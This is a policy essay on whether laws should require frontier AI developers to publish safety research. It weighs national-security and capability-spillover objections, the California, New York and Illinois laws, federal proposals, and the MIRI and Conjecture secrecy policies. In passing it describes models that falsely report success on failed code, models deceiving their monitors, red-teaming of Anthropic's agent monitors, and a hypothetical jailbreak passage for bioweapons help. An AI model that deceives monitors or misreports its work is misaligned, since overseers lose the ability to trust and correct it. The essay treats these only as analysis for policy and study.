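# National security and capability-spillover objections to mandated AI safety publication

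## What publication rules would require and who objects

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also research how to keep those models safe. They largely decide for themselves how much of that research to publish. Some people want a law that requires publication. Others object that published findings would help rival states, chiefly China, or would speed up AI development everywhere. Most of the developers and most of the dispute are in the United States.

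Suppose one such company finds a training method that makes models admit mistakes that earlier models would have hidden. The method also makes them better at long tasks, such as a day-long programming job, because a model that reports an error in the second hour does not spend the next eight building on it. Publishing the method would help other companies make their models more honest, which is a good reason to publish, but a competitor that used it would also get a more capable model. The dispute is over whether the law should leave the decision to publish with the company.

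### Some terms from safety research

Safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. The invented method above belongs to alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Even a capable model can fail to do this. For example, it may write code that does not work and still report success, despite clear evidence of the failure, because training rewarded confident reports more than honest ones.

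Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model. A trained model consists of an enormous list of learned numbers, called weights, and reading them does not explain how the model works. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that go with a particular concept or behaviour, then alter the pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

Some evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Others test what it tends to do when it could gain by lying, and others test the safeguards around it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes a test of safeguards in which David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several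 new vulnerabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a training technique. It starts with a model that has learned to continue text and is not yet much use as an assistant. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and its training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out close to

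1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means a probability of about 88%. The original model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the original model's weights towards answers that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and enough training against it produces bad answers that score well.

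Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is not specific to safety. It should make a model more honest if the people choosing between its answers prefer honest ones, and better at programming if they prefer working code. When research meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable, the gain is called capability spillover, and RLHF is the obvious candidate.

### Five kinds of disclosure

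"Transparency" in AI policy can mean any of five things, and a strong objection to one may not apply to another.

A research finding is knowledge that other people can use. In the example, it is the training method and the experiments behind it, and a competitor with enough computing power could apply the method to its own models. A safety framework is a company policy that sets out which abilities would count as dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A rival would learn very little from it about building a model. Evaluation results describe a particular model. The developer could report that its new model hid mistakes in 2% of test tasks, compared with 11% for the last one, without explaining how it achieved the reduction. An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a model deceiving the staff who monitor it. Model weights are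 the trained model itself, and anyone who has them can run it without reading a paper.

Evaluation results and research findings can overlap. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how they have tested the safeguards on models they use internally, including whether they tried to get a model to consistently fool its monitors. A full disclosure would be partly an evaluation result and partly a research finding. The distinction is still clear enough to classify the laws, and "publication mandate" here means a legal duty to make research findings public.

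### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the only one of the three state laws already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its heaviest duties do not apply until 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

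All three laws share much of their wording. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put most of the burden on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

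AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with a justification. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capability, the use of outside assessors, the risks from models that the company uses only internally, and how the company protects unreleased weights from theft. That last requirement pushes developers towards secrecy about weights. Each new model also requires a transparency report. Much of the report is routine (release date, languages, intended uses), but large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

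Incident reports go to the state, and all three laws exempt them from public-records requests. The public instead gets an annual report of anonymous, aggregated information. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
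| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, with a redacted report made public |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duty to publish research findings | None | None | None |

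The last row matters most for the company with the honesty method. The company would have to summarise its risk assessments before releasing a model, but it would not have to disclose the method.

An alarming discovery could also go largely unpublished. Suppose the company's researchers found that a common training technique teaches models to deceive their monitors. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act counts this sort of deception as a critical safety incident, as do the other two laws, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to bring it out and materially increases catastrophic risk. Researchers who study deception usually build such tests. The company might mention the finding in a sentence or two of a risk assessment summary, and could leave the finding itself unpublished.

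In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge the industry's internal research on the effects of its technology and state that public trust would benefit from more information about frontier capabilities. However, the law's duties cover only frameworks, summaries and incidents. Developers may also redact what they publish on grounds that include trade secrets and national security. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest because its auditors see the unredacted documents, but their job is to check compliance with the statute, which contains no duties concerning research.

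The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports on how a developer has used a model, including to build and test other models.

### What Congress has before it

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes turning the state laws into a federal one. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common set of rules that the states worked out, and federal law would then override state laws on the same risks. Developers would publish frameworks and transparency reports, submit to yearly audits, report incidents and protect their model weights.

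The main addition is a compulsory test before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, would evaluate the most capable ones and recommend safeguards. It could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, which would extend the duty to disclose evaluation results. OpenAI's proposal on research is much weaker. It would give legal certainty to developers that share evaluation methods and lessons from incidents, so that they may cooperate on safety. Sharing would be voluntary, and the public would not necessarily see what was shared.

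Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint line by line in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026). She judges the transparency rules the easiest part to enact, because companies and states have already produced templates. She is more doubtful about the rest, because OpenAI never defines "severe risk", on which several duties depend, and there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. A publication mandate would have a definition problem at least as bad. The statute would have to define a safety finding, which is difficult when a result such as the honesty method is also a capability finding.

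Two days after OpenAI released its blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act with four colleagues, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Like the blueprint, it would require companies to publish frameworks and transparency reports. Companies would also have to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and auditors licensed by CAISI would judge both whether a company's precautions are adequate and whether it follows its own rules. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

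The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do, because it does not require actual harm. But the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte lists federal prize competitions for research in areas such as interpretability, but no duty on companies to publish what they find.

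The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July, the draft's six sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. It would also require published frameworks, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum standards for them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

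OpenAI expanded its own request in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, including a requirement that developers notify any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during testing. A sceptical report, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, pointed out that well-funded laboratories already do everything on the list, so the rules would mostly burden smaller firms. A publication mandate would be harder on the large companies because it would cover work they now choose not to publish.

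### Two objections and four positions

Opponents of a mandate make two similar-sounding objections. The first is that publication would narrow the United States' lead over a rival. The second is that publication would bring more capable AI sooner, whoever builds it, and leave less time to make it safe.

People worried about position and people worried about pace would judge the spread of the honesty method differently. If American companies shared it among themselves and kept it from everyone else, the American lead would grow. That would satisfy someone worried about position but not someone worried about pace, because several of the world's strongest developers would be moving faster. If every developer in the world gained equally, the lead would stay the same, but someone worried about pace would consider this the worst outcome.

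Both concerns can appear in the same document. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of how a company uses its internal models could reveal its working methods to competitors. They also have a concern about pace, that news of one company shifting computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This may be enough for facts about a model, but it works less well for a research finding, because other researchers need the details to use it.

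OpenAI also raises both concerns but does not apply either to publishing research. Its blueprint treats America's lead in computing power as a safety strategy, while Lehane calls for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

Views on what should happen to a finding like the honesty method tend to fall into four groups. Supporters of wide publication would have the law require its release along with other safety findings, and the most far-reaching version of this view calls for total research transparency. Opponents of any mandate would let the company decide, and would expect it to hold back methods that add much to capability. Advocates of classified or export-controlled channels would restrict the method to people with a security clearance and a need to know, or forbid the company to share it with foreigners without a licence. Others would decide finding by finding,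 based on how much publishing the method would reveal, and might release the honesty test and the results but let only vetted researchers see the training recipe.

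## The case that publication would help rival states

People who oppose a mandate because of China believe that AI capability is a strategic asset and that the United States leads by only a few months. Some safety findings, such as the honesty method, would make a rival's models more capable as well as safer. If the law forced American companies to publish these findings, a rival could read what it would otherwise have to work out or steal, and the American lead would shrink.

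These arguments come mostly from writing about espionage, computer chips or diplomacy with China. They also apply to a publication mandate, though some apply better than others.

### How safety research could help a rival

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, states most clearly the claim that safety findings can also advance AI capabilities. It examines how American and Chinese experts could work together on AI safety without also advancing Chinese AI, and describes three ways such cooperation could go wrong.

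Some safety methods are directly dual-use. RAND's example is RLHF, which could just as well train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. Other tools could be repurposed. For example, a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack could also help a developer train that skill into a model. Finally, some research produces insights that later improve the design of AI systems. Interpretability researchers mostly want evidence that a model is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries inspired changes to the basic building blocks of models. The new designs were more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers, who are short of chips because of American export controls.

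A publication mandate would matter more for some of these than for others. Everyone already has RLHF, so the concern is about whatever replaces it. A company could publish the results of a cyber evaluation and keep the test problems private. Spillover from insights is the hardest to prevent, because nobody can tell in advance which interpretability paper will lead to a better design.

RAND also argues, without relying on capability spillover, that sharing the technology of "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster. An army will hesitate to rely on a system that ignores orders or invents facts, but it may deploy the system if American research fixes those faults. That could make China a more formidable competitor. It could also put somewhat safer but still unreliable AI into military roles, where a failure might start a crisis or cause accidents that spread beyond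 China's borders. American officials once withheld nuclear launch controls from Pakistan for a similar reason.

This argument applies even to findings that don't advance capabilities, but it assumes that unreliability keeps AI out of dangerous uses in China. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If the military will use unreliable models anyway, better safety methods would make accidents less likely but also make the weapons work better.

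RAND recommended discussing risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting instead of cooperating on technical work. The three state laws require disclosure on much the same subjects. Someone who accepts RAND's reasoning could support all three laws and still oppose a publication mandate.

### Protecting the lead, in 2024 and now

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to estimate the value of the American lead in the race to build AI that matches people at most tasks. He wanted companies to secure their algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, years before model weights needed the same protection.

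Better algorithms get the same performance out of less computing power. Aschenbrenner put the gain at about half an order of magnitude a year, so a developer that is *t* years ahead in algorithms has an advantage equivalent to

10^(0.5*t*)

times as much computing power. A one-year lead is worth a factor of about three, and a two-year lead a factor of ten. He guessed that export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold. The United States was therefore paying heavily to deny China chips while leaking secrets of similar value. On the same formula, a lead of seven months is worth about twice the computing power.

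He also thought of the lead as a safety measure, because American developers who were a year or two ahead would have time to be careful at the most dangerous stage. If they were only a month or two ahead, they would be in an arms race with no time for safety.

Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about spies and careless talk, since the leading companies had by then stopped publishing their advances. He thought failing to protect algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. By 2026, people who wanted to protect the lead over China were giving more attention to chips and distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

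Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda, testified to a House committee that April. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) counted training methods among the secrets that China wants to steal and warned that theft could let Chinese developers leapfrog years of American research. If stealing something like the honesty method would harm the United States, publishing it would do at least as much harm, so the objection to a mandate follows easily from testimony about theft. In a brief published the same day, *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) quoted Aschenbrenner on lax security but began with distillation. He wrote that without distillation, the American lead might be far larger than seven months.

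Anthropic wants American developers to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It blames the closeness of Chinese models on access to restricted American chips, through smuggling and overseas data centres, and on access to American models, chiefly for distillation. It does not list published research as a cause. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) gives a longer list, which adds espionage, returning researchers and purchased training environments, but it also omits published research.

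This counts against the objection, because these writers have every reason to name any leak they can find. However, companies already withhold much of what would help a rival most, and a mandate would change that, so published research could become a larger leak even if it is a minor one today.

Anthropic also competes commercially with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as beyond question.

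### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates from 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months, largely because they measure different things.

The research group Epoch AI, which Mahmood cites, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills, and only models whose weights anyone can download. It puts the best of these four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

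Comparisons of test scores make the gap look much smaller. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at around 3%. But a few percent can represent months of work, especially on a test on which all the leading models score highly.

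In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 shook the belief that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

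*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), found that the size of K3's lag behind American models depended heavily on the measure used. K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for the difficulty of each test. Both figures measure how much earlier American models reached K3's level. The analyst also estimated that Chinese developers would need roughly seven to twelve months to match the best American model of the time. That forecast is less certain but more relevant here, because it estimates how long an American advantage lasts.

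By December the gap appeared to be widening. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models are ahead again, the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) noted that no Chinese model remained in Artificial Analysis's top ten. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the drop came from harder software and research tasks that Artificial Analysis had added to the test in late October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the older version, but 祁 considers the new version a better guide to what models can do.

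Most estimates of the American lead in months fall between four and nine, and the lead is larger on long, difficult tasks. Access to chips and models affects the lead. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that American restrictions on both were delaying major Chinese releases. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

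### Why a few months could matter

According to scaling01, the length of programming task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, where length is the time a person would need. At that rate, a developer seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks more than three times as long as its rival's can. If its best model can manage an eight-hour task, its rival's can manage one of about two and a half hours. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would let the developer's models handle tasks about eleven times as long, and the rival's model would be limited to tasks of about 40 minutes.

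Progress may already be speeding up in this way. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, probably because the company uses AI so heavily in its own research. 祁 fears that Chinese developers will fall further behind every month, rather than trailing by a fixed delay, because each American model will help to build the next. An insight that gave a developer a small head start in such a process could become very valuable.

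But a rival also needs chips to use what it reads. Anthropic describes better algorithms as a multiplier of computing power, not a substitute for it. A published method that made training 10% more efficient would help the United States and China by 10% each, and the country with more chips would gain more in absolute terms. The United States would give up the 10% advantage it could have had by keeping the method secret, but China would still be short of chips.

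A few months would also matter less if China had other priorities. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified at the same hearing as Mahmood, said that Chinese policymakers care less about building the most powerful general AI than about efficient models, wide adoption and robotics. Anthropic would answer that a government that controls a new military capability can still deploy it within weeks.

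tilmanr and Schaeffer ask a different question: how large would the gap be if American companies slowed down to work on safety? On this view, as on Aschenbrenner's, the lead is valuable because it can be spent on caution. This creates a difficulty for anyone who would protect it by withholding safety findings. American developers would have more time to be careful, and everyone else would have less to be careful with.

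### Whether rivals would find it anyway

Chinese researchers may reach the same findings independently. Chan told the committee that distillation does not fully explain China's progress, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers, such as designs that reduce the computing a model needs. Rediscovery could also happen at many different companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan.

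Mahmood is more sceptical. He argues that Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind, which copying would explain and independent innovation would not. This is weak evidence, because a steady lag could also come from a shortage of chips or from knowing what a leader has already shown to be possible. The lag has also not been very steady, according to the British figures.

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same secrets eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if the leading companies start to progress much faster.

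The strength of RAND's answer depends on how much a finding is worth and how long a rival would take to reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honesty method is worth two weeks of progress and Chinese developers would need six months to find it. Publishing it would cut a seven-month lead by two weeks, and the loss would disappear after six months. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of more honest models. But a mandate would cover every such finding. If American companies made ten a year, they would have about five at any given time that China had not yet found. Publishing all of them would cut the lead by ten weeks, or about a third, though American companies would regain some of this by learning from one another's papers. RAND's answer therefore works better against a mandate than against the publication of any single paper.

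The spillover argument applies to a finding only if it adds to capability and the company could keep it secret if the law allowed. The rival must also lack the finding, be unable to discover it soon, and have the chips to use it. Many safety findings will fail at least one of these conditions, so the argument supports exceptions to a mandate more strongly than it supports having no mandate.

The objection is strongest when the rival is a few months behind, because it can use a new finding at once but has not yet discovered it. Most current estimates put China a few months behind. A rival that is years behind may be unable to use findings about the most advanced models. One that has caught up has probably made most of the discoveries already, and may publish some that American companies want, as DeepSeek did with its work on efficiency.

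## The case that safety research speeds up AI development everywhere

Some alignment researchers have argued against publishing their own field's work because they worry about the pace of AI development, whichever country leads. They believe that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to align it.

### Why a shared gain could be a net loss

Far more people work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) than on alignment. Alignment researchers debating publication in 2024 put the ratio at more than ten to one.

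A finding that speeds up both capabilities and alignment research does not necessarily make things worse, because the effect depends on how much it speeds up each. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is five years away and that solving alignment would take six years at the current pace, so alignment would come 12 months too late. A finding that sped up both by 10% would bring dangerous AI in about 4.5 years and alignment in about 5.5, reducing the gap to about 11 months. If the finding instead sped up capabilities by 10% and alignment by only 2%, the gap would grow to about 16 months.

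People who make this objection have two reasons to expect publication to speed up capabilities more than alignment. Alignment may depend on a chain of discoveries that must be made in order, so extra help may not speed it up much. Alignment researchers can also share findings privately with people they trust, in which case most of the readers publication adds would be working on capabilities.

Tamsin Leake, co-founder of a small European alignment organisation called Orthogonal, concluded from this in 2024 that alignment researchers should share their ideas about AI only in private conversations, and should keep an idea to themselves if they had nowhere safe to share it. Her test was whether a finding helps alignment more than capabilities, and she thought almost nothing passes. The main exception was theoretical work on what aims an AI should have, rather than how to give it those aims.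 Leake also unlisted some of her own posts because she thought people were careless about such risks.

### Who the knowledge harms

These writers often call a dangerous finding an "infohazard", a word with two meanings. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, wanted to reserve it for knowledge that harms the person who has it, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He settled on "exfohazard" for knowledge that makes society worse off if it spreads, though it might benefit the person who has it. An example is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials, which that person could use or sell.

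If the honesty method is dangerous at all, it is an exfohazard, which is information whose spread can cause harm. The holder of an exfohazard often has a good reason to use it. If a company kept the honesty method secret, the method wouldn't spread, but the company would still apply it to its own models and could build more capable AI with it.

A publication mandate would apply to frontier developers, whose alignment researchers already work alongside capabilities teams. A finding has therefore usually reached some of the people who could misuse it before anyone considers publishing it. This weakens the objection to a mandate, although publication would still spread the finding to every other company.

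### How MIRI and Conjecture kept their research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, decided in 2018 to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless staff chose to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares (2018) explained the decision in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*.

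MIRI was looking for a basic theory of how to build AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal. Soares did not know whether such a theory would also help capabilities, and he used two examples from mathematics to show how it might turn out. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought that MIRI should spread a theory of this kind as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. A theory like that might open up new capabilities research five or ten years later. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind MIRI would find, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

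He added that this worry matters less if powerful AI is close, because a new theory would have little time to change how people build it. By that reasoning, the case for keeping basic theory private is probably weaker now than it was in 2018.

Privacy also helped MIRI's researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside.

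Soares expected secrecy to do MIRI substantial harm by making it harder to recruit researchers, judge candidates and raise money, and by reducing outside feedback. According to a later MIRI strategy update, he wrote in December 2020 that the research push had "largely failed". Secrecy left few outsiders able to spot problems earlier, though it may not have caused the failure.

The alignment start-up Conjecture wrote more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classified every project as secret, private or public. A secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it, while staff could discuss a private one with particular groups. Staff could publish private work only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job.

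The company gave a reason for telling so few people. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. A frontier developer with 1,000 people would find this much harder, since even 99.9% reliability per person gives only a 37% chance.

Conjecture also treated it as dangerous to reveal that it was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. *What are information hazards* explains that pointing to a powerful idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public, because it saves other people the search. By this reasoning, a mandate could do harm even when it forced a company to publish something already in print.

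### Soares on interpretability

In 2023 Soares applied the argument to interpretability, which he considered some of the best safety research that many people could work on at once. He worried that capabilities researchers would use a better understanding of models to build stronger ones.

Soares guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights of that kind, and he thought that keeping it private would hinder the field's growth. But he expected it to produce serious capability improvements before it had advanced far enough to prevent a disaster, and he thought researchers would need to stop publishing before those improvements arrived. He suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He also thought it was much more important for people to stop publishing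 direct capabilities research.

His argument poses a problem for a publication mandate because it implies that publishing becomes more dangerous as the research succeeds. A law that did little harm in its first year might require publication of a major capability advance in its fifth, unless legislators had given someone the power to make exceptions.

Critics in the same discussion thought Soares was wrong about how interpretability makes progress. He seemed to expect progress to come from a few big insights, which a small group could keep to itself. The critics expected it to come from useful tools, which improve as thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults, as happened with early cars and open-source software. One critic would have accepted capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let every developer look inside its models.

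### Replies from other safety researchers

The most common reply is that alignment work has rarely advanced capabilities. RLHF is the usual counterexample, though people disagree about how much it sped up progress. One participant in the 2023 discussion knew of only two interpretability papers that had improved language models, both from the same laboratory, and said most gains had come from larger models and trial and error. But someone else pointed out that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, which could lead capabilities researchers to look to interpretability for ideas.

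The ten-to-one ratio also supports another reply to the objection. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was as productive as the researchers already there, the capabilities workforce would grow by less than 10%. Safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities must be much smaller than that. Suppose that, in the earlier example, it speeds up capabilities research by 2%. Ending publication would remove that contribution and delay dangerous AI by about five weeks. If it also slowed alignment research by just 10%, solving alignment would take eight months longer.

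This is a strong reply as long as safety researchers produce ordinary results. It would fail if they were unusually likely to find something like probability theory, since one such discovery could matter more than years of average work. The critics saw no reason to think they were. Leake answered that safety researchers don't need to be unusually good, only good enough to make some contribution, but that doesn't explain why the contribution would outweigh the loss to alignment.

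Critics also said that ideas alone are worth little, because capabilities researchers hear more of them than they can test and ignore most that come without strong experimental results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) presents evidence that partly supports this. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so testing them properly takes a lot of computing power. But developers found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research in future. Systems that can read and test thousands of papers would overlook fewer good ideas than people do, so the critics' argument is probably weaker now than it was in 2024.

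Keeping research private also makes it harder to get criticism and attract new researchers. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether its test scores improve. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a theory about how models learn to deceive is correct, so alignment researchers depend more on other people to find their mistakes. New researchers need published work to show what they can do, and some become so afraid of causing harm that they produce very little. One newcomer urged others to check their work for danger before publishing, but later withdrew much of that advice after deciding that too much caution had slowed the newcomer's own progress.

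Leake accepted that less sharing would make alignment harder to solve, but still preferred it to the current amount of publishing. The replies seem more convincing than the case for a general refusal to publish. They are less convincing against Soares's position, because he wanted interpretability researchers to publish until their findings became powerful, and most of the evidence comes from before that point.

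### Where they stand in 2025 and 2026

MIRI no longer relies on keeping its own research private. It began moving towards policy and communications in mid-2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In their bestselling 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argued that the race to build superintelligence has put humanity on course for disaster. MIRI describes its main task as raising the alarm.

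It now wants governments to restrict dangerous research by law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the three American state laws. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

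Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that countries obey such research bans. In one, inspectors would review research in sensitive areas before publication, which is almost the reverse of a publication mandate. The paper does not settle which research a treaty should ban, so it leaves open how much alignment and interpretability work researchers could still publish.

Conjecture's website still carries its 2022 policy. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization* that Orthogonal had adopted that policy as a precedent for its internal sharing and planned to leave its own posts unlisted by default. In 2026 Leake's profile still described her as Orthogonal's head of research.

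### Why secret sharing with a government may not help

Someone worried about the pace of AI development would want to know what the government planned to do with sensitive findings before American companies sent them to officials with security clearance. A government that wanted to win an AI race could pass a method for making AI models more honest to a military project or to several favoured companies. Few people would see the method, but they would include some of those best equipped to build more powerful AI.

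The older policies would rule out sharing with a government that is racing to develop AI. Conjecture wanted to keep dangerous findings from anyone who did not need them, because each new person could leak them. In 2018, MIRI left room to share with closed groups that took security seriously and were strongly committed to the common good. A racing government might keep secrets very well but lack that commitment.

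Leake doubts that telling governments how powerful AI has become would make them cautious. She tentatively thinks the harm from some states deciding to build powerful AI outweighs the benefit from others becoming afraid of it, because one determined builder could be enough to kill everyone.

MIRI is more willing to work with governments if they stop racing. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, and estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Scher lists a secret government project to build superintelligence among the main threats that inspectors should look for. A foreign inspector could find it difficult to distinguish such a project from a classified alignment programme with its own large computers.

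## The case for classified or export-controlled channels

People who worry mainly about China have less reason to distrust the American government with a sensitive finding. If the honesty method is too useful to publish, they can propose that the company send it to cleared officials or keep it under the looser restrictions of export control.

### What a restricted channel could offer

Existing law lets a developer keep an alarming discovery almost entirely to itself. A duty to report such discoveries to cleared officials would therefore increase disclosure without giving China anything. Officials who received reports from several companies could notice when the companies shared a problem and warn agencies using the affected models.

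The case is strongest for findings that are mostly useful to attackers. Suppose a company discovered a short passage of text that made every leading model help with biological weapons, and developers needed three months to fix the weakness. Publishing the passage would give attackers three months to use it. If the company kept quiet, its competitors would go on selling vulnerable models. Through a restricted channel, the government could warn every developer without telling anyone else.

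Officials also know things that companies don't. A tester needs classified details of weapon design to judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work.

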